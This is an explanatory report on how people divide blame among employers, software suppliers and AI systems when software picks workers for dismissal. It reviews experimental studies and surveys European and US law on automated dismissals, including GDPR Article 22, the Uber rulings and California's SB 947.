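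Suppose an onlooker thinks the warehouse worker's employer deserves 70 points of blame and the software supplier 30. A researcher then asks about the AI system as well, and the onlooker thinks it deserves 20. The table shows what could happen next.

| What the onlooker does | Employer | Supplier | AI system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates only the employer and the supplier | 70 | 30 | – | 100 |
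| Adds blame for the AI on a separate scale | 70 | 30 | 20 | 120 |
| Shrinks all three ratings to fit a total of 100 | 58 | 25 | 17 | 100 |
| Takes the AI's 20 points from the employer | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

An onlooker who scales down the ratings so that they total 100 still blames the employer as much as before, even though the employer's share falls from 70 to 58. An onlooker who takes the AI's points from the employer's share now blames the employer somewhat less. A researcher who sees only that the employer's share has fallen can't tell which of these happened.

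The same problem would have distorted the results of the hiring experiment. If Lima and colleagues' average ratings are converted into shares, Systemy's share of the blame is 37% when it gives no reason for rejecting Taylor and 38% when it rejects her for being a woman, although participants blamed the firm much more in the second case. The AI system's share falls from 30% to 24%, although blame for it barely changed.

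Separate scales have a weakness too. Participants can blame one party more without blaming another less, so their ratings don't show whom they would choose if only one could be punished. A fixed total suits questions about how to split a compensation bill, while separate scales are better for finding out whether customers are angry with the employer.

### When jurors have to take the AI off the list

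Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know what jurors do with blame that the law won't let them place on a machine, so they asked participants to divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that provided the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. Each participant judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deleted business data.

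About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. They blamed it most often in the manuscript and data cases, where the company that provided the AI had helped cause the harm. People who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI system in the case.

The researchers then told all the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who had first divided it the same way in the manuscript case now gave different divisions from one another.

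| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second division, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second division, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second division, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave all of the AI's share of the fault to the company. Participant B divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. Participant C raised the combined share of the victim and the user by more than the AI's 15%, so the company ended up with less fault than before.

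Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI to the victim or the user. By their broader measure, it happened in 73% of the 97 cases where participants had assigned the AI some fault. This measure counts participant B's answer as leakage because it rests on the assumption that the company should absorb all the fault moved from the AI, much as an employer often has to answer for its employees' mistakes. If proportional spreading doesn't count as leakage, the figure drops to 27%.

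The lower figure is better evidence that people turned against victims or users. Even that figure may be too high, because people sometimes change their answers when asked again, and there was no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing the new rule.

These findings would mean something different in a workplace. When an employer buys ranking software, the supplier is the company that provides the AI, the employer is its user and the dismissed worker is the victim. Fault that shifts to the user would fall on the employer, which chose the software and acted on its results, and many people would consider that fair.

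Shifting blame to the victim is more worrying. Someone who can't blame the program might decide that the woman in the warehouse should have checked her attendance record. The victim's share of the blame rose in about 41% of the 97 divisions by the broader measure, and in about 14% by the narrower one. But some of the victims in the experiment had been careless, for example by ignoring advice to back up their data, so a worker who had done nothing wrong might well escape blame.

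### Sharing responsibility with an AI teammate

People can also assign more of the responsibility to the person who works alongside an AI system. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 1,801 people about a team that assesses bank loans. The team paired a human employee with either an AI system or a human colleague. Participants learned that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but not which member had caused it.

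Participants divided responsibility with a slider that had the employee at one end and the teammate at the other. Some imagined being the employee, while others judged someone else. The table shows the employee's average share out of 100.

| Mistake and point of view | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, oneself (first experiment) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified client information, someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 |
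| Filing error, someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans that clients couldn't afford, oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination, oneself (fourth experiment) | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Discrimination, someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The employee's share was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI teammate in every comparison, even when participants were judging themselves. This seems to be partly because people think an AI system has less freedom to decide for itself. In the second experiment, this belief statistically explained a little under half of the difference. How much of a mind people saw in the teammate did not explain the difference.

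In both the loan case and the bank hack, people gave more blame to whoever seemed freer to choose. The AI in the bank hack got more blame than Brown when it had decided on its own to break the law, whereas the loan system just did its part of a routine job.

Nyilasy and colleagues describe their participants as taking more responsibility on themselves, but the slider can't quite show that, because any responsibility participants took off the teammate automatically went to the employee. Someone who thinks a computer can't be responsible for anything would have to move the slider all the way towards the employee, even if they felt no guiltier than they would with a human teammate. In the first experiment, people who imagined working with AI still placed slightly more than half of the responsibility on it.

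The slider also left out the AI system's developer and the bank, which had designed the work and put the system on the team. Lima and colleagues' participants blamed the firm and the developer heavily when they could, so many of Nyilasy and colleagues' participants might have blamed the bank if the slider had included it.

A manager who approves a layoff list in five minutes is in a similar position to the loan officer. If a company announces that "the manager and the system" chose the ten names, it gives the public the same two choices as the slider, and the manager is likely to get more of the blame. No published experiment seems to have described a dismissal and let participants rate the manager, the executives, the company, the supplier and the software separately. Researchers would need such an experiment to find out whether people would still blame the manager as much once they thought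 about the executives who gave her five minutes.

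## Does handing a decision to a machine protect the people in charge?

Handing a decision to a machine seems to protect the people in charge a little, but not in every experiment. It helps most when people would otherwise suspect prejudice. Little evidence suggests that managers delegate to machines to avoid blame. In the only one of these experiments that involved dismissals, 25% of participants let an algorithm judge whom to dismiss and 21% let it judge whom to promote, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other experiments involved puzzles, hiring, sales forecasts and checking documents, so they are only indirect evidence about firing.

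### Passing the blame to another person

Suppose a director wants to cut ten jobs and tells a department head to pick the names. The staff may blame the department head, although the director made the more important decision. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether delegating an unfair choice to another person shifts blame in this way. According to the summary in Maasland and Weißmüller's *Blame the Machine?* (2022), people blamed whoever carried out the decision rather than the person responsible for it.

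The person who takes the blame may have had no real choice. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) describes one experiment in which people shifted blame to someone who was effectively powerless, and another in which they shifted it even though delegating had ruled out any fair outcome. A department head could therefore be blamed even if a director had left no good options.

The effect is less clear when the director delegates to a ranking program. People can't punish a program by docking its pay or shouting at it, so those who want to punish someone might punish the director instead, or they might punish nobody.

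### Punishment after a machine's mistake

Feier and colleagues tested this with 149 people at a German university. Each participant had five minutes to solve ten picture puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. For about half of them the delegate was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to be as accurate as the people in the room.

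The choice affected a third participant, who earned extra money only if one of the ten answers, drawn at random, was right. This participant could then raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4, and had to name an amount for each of four possible cases before learning which one had happened. The table shows the average amounts.

| Possible delegate | Result | Chooser used own answers | Chooser delegated |
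|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | Success | +€2.03 | +€2.09 |
| Another person | Failure | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
| Algorithm | Success | +€2.38 | +€2.70 |
| Algorithm | Failure | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |

All the averages are positive, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward. After a failure, choosers who had delegated to another person got about the same as choosers who had failed by themselves. Those who had delegated to the algorithm got about 45 cents more than those who had failed by themselves, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

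Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people, but their evidence is thin. They compared delegating with doing the task oneself, and did not report a direct test of delegating to a machine against delegating to a person. After a failure, people who had delegated to the machine got 47 cents more than those who had delegated to another participant, but the reported figures imply that this gap could easily be due to chance. After a success, the gap was 61 cents, which was also not statistically significant. Participants may therefore have slightly approved of using the machine whatever the result, rather than being especially forgiving when it failed.

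Nobody in this experiment did anything wrong, either. Participants got about four of the ten puzzles wrong on average and the algorithm did equally well, so delegating was a sensible choice that sometimes turned out badly. That is close to the case of an employer who buys decent software and is unlucky, but very different from that of an employer who picks criteria that will rank older staff lowest. The second employer would be engaging in agency laundering if they then presented the ranking as neutral.

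### Outrage at a biased algorithm

Discrimination is a harder test, because people have a reason to be angry. Unlike the work by Lima and colleagues, *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, compared an algorithm with a human recruiter in several studies of sex discrimination in hiring.

In one of them, 770 Americans read about AeonTech, a fictitious technology company that hired almost no women. Either an HR specialist or a self-learning algorithm had screened the applications and given women lower ratings. Participants' outrage averaged 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. They thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and this belief statistically explained the whole gap in outrage. Earlier research, including a 2021 paper by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, had suggested that people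 see less of a mind in algorithms than in humans. People who doubt that a program can dislike women have less reason to be outraged when it discriminates against them.

But participants were rating their anger at the screening, and the people in charge care more about anger at the company. Bigman and colleagues measured anger at the company in another study, with 458 participants. They asked once when participants knew only who or what had screened the applications, and again after participants learned of the discrimination.

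| Outrage at the company (0–100) | Algorithm screened | HR specialist screened |
|---|---|---|
| Before hearing of the discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| After hearing of it | 64.5 | 60.2 |

The discrimination made people angrier whether an algorithm or an HR specialist was responsible, but the increase was 8 points smaller with the algorithm. This didn't help the company that used the algorithm, because people had already disliked that choice before the discrimination. It ended up slightly worse off than the company that used the HR specialist, though the difference was not significant.

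Bigman and colleagues did find some protection when 211 participants compared two companies that hired unusually few women, one because of an algorithm and the other because of an HR specialist. On a scale that combined blame, anger and the wish to punish, the company with the algorithm scored 54 and the other 60. When other participants read that both companies hired unusually many women, the company with the algorithm got less praise, 42 compared with 51. Relying on an algorithm may therefore reduce the praise an employer gets for good outcomes more than it reduces the blame for bad ones.

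Customers rarely compare two employers that behave identically except for their software, so the study with one company is probably the better guide to public reaction. But asking about outrage before introducing the discrimination may have reminded that study's participants of their objection to the algorithm and kept their later ratings high.

The largest benefit for a company came in a study of legal liability. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that female applicants were suing AeonTech under a law that required proof of intentional prejudice. Agreement that the company was liable averaged 67 out of 100 when an HR specialist had screened the applications and 49 when an algorithm had. The question strongly favored the company, because people doubt that algorithms have intentions. A question about carelessness might have produced a different result.

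Women might also have answered differently. In a British sample of about 1,500 people, men were clearly less outraged by sex discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was. The drop among women was smaller and only borderline significant. An employer therefore can't assume that the people it has harmed will react as mildly as others do.

People may also be less outraged by a program and still demand as much from the company. Bigman and colleagues asked 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms to imagine that either a program or an HR specialist had discriminated against women at their own company. The employees were somewhat less outraged by the program, at 6.2 out of 7 compared with 6.6. But the extent to which they wanted the company to apologise, audit itself and hire more women did not differ significantly between the two cases. The gap in outrage was widest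 among those who said they knew most about AI, so it may not shrink as people become familiar with the technology.

### Do managers delegate to avoid blame?

A manager can exploit this protection only if she expects it. The participants in the puzzle experiment seem not to have expected it, since 46% delegated when the delegate was a person and 56% when it was an algorithm, which is not a significant difference. People who thought they had done worse on the puzzles were more likely to delegate. The participants were apparently trying to win money for the third participant rather than protect themselves.

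Maasland and Weißmüller looked for the motive in a decision that managers might well want to avoid. They asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to imagine being a senior manager at a large company and predict how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants. In one version, the company would promote those who scored above a threshold, and in the other, it would dismiss those who scored below one. Participants could make the predictions themselves or use an algorithm's. Some had first watched the algorithm make ten practice predictions and seen its mistakes.

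The table shows how many chose the algorithm.

| | Promotions | Dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Had not seen it make predictions | 22 of 77 (29%) | 25 of 81 (31%) |
| Had seen it make predictions | 6 of 59 (10%) | 13 of 71 (18%) |
| Everyone | 28 of 136 (21%) | 38 of 152 (25%) |

If people wanted a machine to take the blame, they should have used it more for dismissals. They used it only about 4 percentage points more, and with groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points less to 14 points more. When Maasland and Weißmüller adjusted for participants' confidence in forecasts by people and by algorithms, the estimate changed direction and was still not significant.

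Seeing the algorithm make mistakes had a much clearer effect. The share of participants who used it fell from 30% to 15%, although it was about as accurate as they were. Their distrust of the algorithm seems to have been stronger than any wish to use it to avoid blame.

This is the most relevant experiment for dismissals, but it is a weak test of blame avoidance because nobody could blame the participants. The engineers and the company were imaginary. Participants did not have to face an angry employee or explain a mistake to a boss, and the only thing at stake was their chance of winning a shopping voucher. The result suggests that the unpleasantness of dismissing people, without any threat of blame, is not enough to make most people leave the decision to an algorithm.

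Other researchers have made participants answer for their decisions. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch mention a 2014 study in which people who expected to have to justify themselves preferred to let software make travel arrangements. Their own experiment, with real managers, suggests the opposite.

Aschauer and colleagues asked 143 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to imagine running a business that makes walking aids and to forecast its sales. Each manager received a recommended forecast from either a marketing expert or an AI system, and could change it. The recommendation was deliberately poor, so a manager who wanted to be accurate should have changed it. Managers whose forecast missed by more than 10% would have to write an explanation to the board. In half of the versions, managers who kept the recommended forecast were excused from this, so trying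 to improve the forecast meant giving up that protection.

The table shows how far managers moved the forecast on average. A small number means that they stuck closely to bad advice.

| Adviser | No excuse for following the advice | Excuse for following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.1% (43 managers) | 2.8% (23 managers) |
| AI system | 5.2% (44 managers) | 6.0% (33 managers) |

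The chance to blame the adviser roughly halved managers' changes to the forecast when the adviser was human, but did not reduce them when it was an AI system. Aschauer and colleagues conclude that managers prefer to share responsibility with people because they can't be sure their bosses will accept that an AI system is to blame.

That reading is plausible, but the evidence falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The researchers also excluded 82 managers who misunderstood the instructions, and the group with the expert and the excuse had only 23 people. If some versions were harder to follow than others, the remaining groups may have differed from the start. The explanation about bosses also doesn't fit the design perfectly, since the rules excused managers who followed the advice whether it came from the AI system or the expert.

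Managers who felt more comfortable interacting with the AI system changed its forecast less (by 4.5%, compared with 6.9% among the others). Aschauer and colleagues take this as a sign that managers will share responsibility with software that seems socially competent. But the two groups had only 33 managers in total, so this is weak evidence.

Managers may even feel more responsible when the advice comes from software. *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes three experiments in which more than 400 managers had to decide whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates to make recruitment more effective. They took more responsibility for the possible breach of ethics when an algorithm had recommended using the information than when the HR department had. The difference disappeared when the scenario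 raised no ethical problem.

The university's account gives no figures, so the effect could be large or trivial, but its direction matches the loan experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues. A manager can plausibly tell herself that an HR department thought about the ethics and decided the breach was justified, but she can't tell herself that about a program, at least if she thinks of it as a tool.

Not every study finds this extra sense of responsibility. Feier and colleagues describe an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people divided money together with either a person or a machine. Participants felt about as responsible and as guilty with a machine as with a person. None of this suggests that managers feel less responsible because a machine was involved.

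### Blaming an AI "employee"

That could change if companies stop describing AI as a tool. Some now give AI systems names and job titles and list them on the organisation chart next to the staff. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager told researchers about an AI agent at the company called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

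For *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a researcher at Boston University and three colleagues at the management consultancy BCG surveyed 1,261 managers in HR and finance. 23% said that their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation chart. The researchers then gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents, such as job descriptions and budgets, that contained errors. They told some managers that the documents came from an AI tool, others that they came from a human colleague called Alex, and others that they came from an AI team member called Alex-3.

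Calling the AI an employee rather than a tool made no significant difference across all participants. The effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI on their organisation charts. In that group, managers who thought an AI employee had written the documents assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less of the accountability, and the AI system about 8 points more, than managers who thought an AI tool had written them. They also caught 16% fewer errors and asked for 44% more extra reviews by other people.

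BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports the same shifts in accountability and a slightly larger drop in errors caught, but doesn't mention that the draft paper found these effects only in a subgroup. Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) also presents the effects as general. BCG advises companies on how to use AI, so it benefits when executives worry about using it badly.

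The subgroup result could still be real. Wiles and colleagues had a reason to expect it there, because "AI employee" may sound like an empty phrase to managers who have never had one. But Krass reports only 813 usable responses, and if 23% came from organisations with AI on their org charts, about 60 managers in the subgroup saw each label. The figures also come from a March 2026 draft, and *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that the team published a version in July with a new subtitle about delegation and oversight.

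If the finding holds up, the manager in the warehouse firm might check the layoff list less carefully when it comes from "Kevin in HR" than when it comes from a spreadsheet, and feel less responsible for the typing error she missed. But the experiment measured only how managers themselves divided accountability, not whether a boss, a customer or the dismissed worker would accept that Kevin was to blame.

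### When using the machine is the offence

In 2017, after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt, Lufthansa faced a public backlash over a sharp rise in ticket prices. According to an early version of *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), the airline blamed its automated booking system, which had supposedly responded to higher demand. The public stayed angry, and the head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

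The excuse was a poor one because Lufthansa had chosen to let the system set its prices. Bigman and colleagues similarly found that people were more outraged by a biased hiring program when its makers had a record of treating women badly, even though the program did the same thing in each version. Outrage at the program averaged 5.5 out of 7 when participants knew nothing about its makers and 5.8 when they knew of such a record, which was close to the 5.9 for a human who had discriminated. It fell to 5.0 when women ran the company that made the program and men and women there earned the same.

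An employer that wants to shift blame onto software needs people to believe that nobody wanted the harm. People believe this most readily when a program with a good reputation makes an unexpected mistake, and least readily when the employer set the criteria, knew roughly whom they would select and had an interest in the result. If emails later show that executives tested several formulas until one picked the most expensive staff, their use of the software becomes evidence that they planned the outcome.

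People may think worse of an employer for using software to make decisions, even if it has done nothing wrong. In the AeonTech study, before people had heard of any discrimination, they were on average more outraged at the company if it used an algorithm than if it didn't. After they heard of discrimination, they were no less outraged at the company with the algorithm. On average, then, the algorithm didn't help the company's reputation in either case. The study was about screening job applicants, and the objection may well be stronger when an algorithm chooses whom to fire. *When the Automated fire Backfires* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that onlookers think less of a company's ethics when algorithms make its personnel decisions.

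Whether a machine protects the people in charge also depends on the worker's complaint. A worker who thinks her boss has a grudge against her, or against women, may be less angry if a program with a clear rule made the choice. Dismissed workers in Corgnet's laboratory reacted more mildly to such a rule. But the woman in the warehouse lost her job because of a typing error that nobody caught. She has no reason to suspect a grudge that using a program could rule out. Her complaint is that the firm didn't bother to check, and being told "the software chose you" confirms it.

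Using a machine may also protect the company without protecting the manager who signed the list. Feier and colleagues cite research in which people who oversaw an AI system received less blame than people who worked without one. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people who worked with an AI system received more blame than people who worked with a human colleague. These findings are compatible because they compare AI use with different alternatives. A manager who approves a program's list may get less blame than if she had picked the ten names herself, but more than if she had approved a list from a colleague in HR, who could have been asked to explain it.

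## Can an employer blame the software in court?

An employer usually can't blame the software in court. When software picks a worker for dismissal, courts and regulators in Europe and the United States generally treat the decision as the employer's own. The software can't be a defendant because it isn't a legal person. But an employer is liable only if the dismissal broke a law. European law restricts dismissals by software alone, while in most of the United States a private employer can legally fire someone by mistake. In both places, workers may struggle to find out what the software did.

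### Decisions by software alone

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, as Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making* explains. The rule covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which would include losing a job. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. An employer relying on either exception must still let the worker ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

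The rule covers decisions made "solely" by software, so a firm has probably broken it if the bottom ten on its list lose their jobs without anyone looking at the list. Having a manager sign the list wouldn't necessarily change that, because under European privacy regulators' guidelines a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

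In 2023, the EU's highest court further limited this defence in a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An employer that dismisses the workers its software ranks lowest seems to be in much the same position as a lender that rejects applicants with low scores.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

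Ride-hailing drivers brought the best-known cases about work to the Dutch courts. In 2021, drivers won a ruling against the taxi app Ola over automatic deductions from their earnings. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021), their lawyer knew of no earlier court ruling that workers were subject to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further in April 2023, treating several of the companies' processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and deactivating drivers suspected of fraud. Article 22 can therefore apply to pay as well as dismissal. But the Ola appeal concerned drivers' requests for data such as their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", not deactivations, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

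The Uber drivers had lost their accounts, and with them much of their income, after the company accused them of fraud. Uber argued that members of a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this, but the appeal court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or how qualified they were, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person.

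This reasoning matters for any employer that relies on a person signing off on the software's decisions. The court expected Uber to show both that a person had been involved and that their involvement could have changed the decision. Uber, unlike the drivers, had the records that might have shown this.

The court also held that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

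In August 2026, the Dutch privacy regulator imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber about €825 million. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The regulator found that Uber had not properly informed drivers or provided adequate human review. Uber says its policies include human reviews, and called the fine disproportionate. It has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

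The fine gives large companies a strong reason to take human review seriously, but it does little directly for the drivers. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered conduct from 2018 to 2022, so some had waited eight years for a decision. Such fines also go to the state, and drivers who want compensation have to claim it separately.

Workers can also win without Article 22. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) gives this as an example of how an algorithm can punish collective action.

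### New European rules

The Platform Work Directive avoids the argument about "solely" for people who work through apps by requiring that a human make any decision to suspend or dismiss them. Platforms must also give reasons for such decisions and review them if the worker asks. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

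EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, a Hungarian summary of a count by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. (Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries the day before the deadline, leaving out Lithuania.)

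The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. A driver in Germany, which had not published a draft law, still has to rely mainly on the GDPR and ordinary employment law. The directive also doesn't cover the warehouse firm, which isn't a platform.

The EU's AI Act also places duties on ordinary employers. It classes AI systems used for dismissals, promotions and performance monitoring as high-risk. Employers that use one will have to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority and tell workers about the system beforehand. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so a worker dismissed in 2026 may not be able to rely on them.

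### Why American employers answer for their tools

In most of the United States, an employer doesn't need to blame the software for an ordinary mistake, because a private employer can fire a worker for a bad reason or no reason unless a contract or a specific law protects her. If the woman in the warehouse were fired because a clerk mistyped her attendance, that mistake alone usually wouldn't give her a claim.

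A worker might have a legal claim if the software's ranking discriminated. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and other federal laws cover age and disability. An employer can break Title VII by intentionally treating one group worse. It can also break it by using a practice that disproportionately harms one group, unless it shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Lawyers call this second kind disparate impact.

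In a disparate-impact case, the legal test is whether the employer "uses" the practice, so it doesn't matter who built the software. The worker also doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. A director who didn't know that a program ranked women lower could still have to justify using it. Companies therefore lose much of the protection they seemed to get in Bigman and colleagues' study of liability, which assumed a law requiring proof of intent.

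Federal agencies have become less likely to help with disparate-impact claims since April 2025, when President Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority. Workers can still sue, but they may have to pay for an investigation that an agency might once have carried out.

### Can the software company be liable too?

*Mobley v. Workday* is a hiring case that tests whether a software supplier can be liable as well as the employer. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that it discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability.

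The case depends partly on the word "agent", which federal discrimination laws include in their definition of an employer. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, examines whether it can cover a company like Workday. In July 2024, the court allowed the claim to continue because employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The court also rejected the separate argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates.

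Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the judge was partly trying to avoid a loophole. If employers could delegate hiring to software companies that discrimination law didn't cover, applicants might have nobody to sue when those companies discriminated.

In May 2025, the court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join his age claim. Workday had objected that its tools might affect applicants differently from one employer to the next, but the court thought Workday's use of AI to score and screen applicants was enough of a common policy, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage as Court Grants Conditional* (2025). The decision did not settle the merits of the claim. The bar at this stage is low, and courts look at the evidence more strictly later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A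 June 2026 ruling on Workday's attempt to have claims dismissed did not settle the merits either, according to Duane Morris.

If Mobley's argument succeeds, it could well extend to dismissals, since choosing whom to lay off is as much an employer's traditional role as choosing whom to hire. The argument would be weaker against a supplier whose program only sorts staff by a formula the employer wrote, because the 2024 ruling distinguished software that takes part in a decision from software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria. Suing the supplier would add a second defendant without releasing the employer.

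### California's rules

California has gone further than federal law. Since October 2025, its civil rights regulations have explicitly applied discrimination law to automated employment decisions. That month, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped businesses from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. Newsom objected that the bill would require notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported.

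A narrower successor, SB 947, became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had said Newsom's decisions on this and other AI bills would affect their support for him if he ran for president.

Under *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use a result that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software, and describe her data if she asks.

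The law helps workers most by shifting the burden of proof in cases about human review. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is a big advantage for workers because the employer holds nearly all the evidence.

But the reviewer can corroborate the result using only the data that produced it, without checking other relevant information such as personnel files and witness interviews. A manager could compare the warehouse worker's low score with the mistyped attendance figure behind it, see that they match and approve her dismissal. An earlier draft required an independent investigation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Such an investigation would have been more likely to catch the error.

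Lawmakers also weakened the bill by removing a worker's right to sue for damages and replacing "worker" with "employee", according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). They dropped most references to deactivation too, so the law may not help drivers whom the apps treat as self-employed. It regulates pay cuts only if they are disciplinary.

The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If the warehouse firm committed one violation for each of the ten workers, it would owe $5,000, far less than a year's wages for any of them. A court could also award punitive damages, and the Labor Commissioner could seek reinstatement, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). These remedies deter employers much more than the fine does, if the authorities have the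 staff to pursue them.

California's privacy regulations add a stricter test of human involvement for the larger businesses they cover. The table compares the four rules that deal most directly with human involvement.

| Rule | When it applies | What the human must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a significant decision | To keep a decision outside the rule, have the authority and competence to change it and consider the relevant data | In force |
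| Platform Work Directive | A platform suspends or dismisses a worker | Make the decision | Four countries met the deadline |
| California SB 947 | An employer relies solely or primarily on software to discipline or dismiss an employee | Corroborate the software's result | Starts 1 July 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | Software replaces, or nearly replaces, human judgement in a significant decision | To keep a decision outside the rule, understand the result, analyse it with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision | Duties start 1 January 2027 |

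A manager who spends five minutes reviewing ten names would probably not count as meaningfully involved under the GDPR or the privacy regulations. She might under SB 947, if she had compared each score with the data behind it. None of these rules sets a minimum review time.

### The warehouse worker's case

Suppose the clerk recorded 14 missed shifts instead of four for the woman in the warehouse, and the manager approved the list in five minutes. The table shows what she could demand in the EU now, and in California if the firm dismissed her after SB 947 takes effect.

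| Place | What she can demand | From whom | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A copy of her data and correction of the error | The employer, which normally has a month to respond | Correcting the record doesn't give her the job back |
| EU | An explanation of how the program ranked her, and a new decision by a person | The employer | The firm will argue that the manager made the decision |
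| EU | Her job back or compensation | An employment court or tribunal | The deadline may be short (three weeks in Germany) |
| California | Notice that software was the main basis for the decision, and a description of her data | The employer | The firm may deny that it relied "primarily" on software |
| California | An investigation and penalties | The Labor Commissioner | The law doesn't define "termination", so the firm may argue that it excludes layoffs |
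| California | Compensation for discrimination | The employer and possibly the supplier | She needs evidence about other workers |

In Europe, the worker's strongest argument may be that her employer used unlawful criteria to choose whom to lay off. German employers, for example, generally have to choose by length of service, age, dependants and severe disability, so a list based on performance and attendance could be unlawful even if a manager had drawn it up without software.

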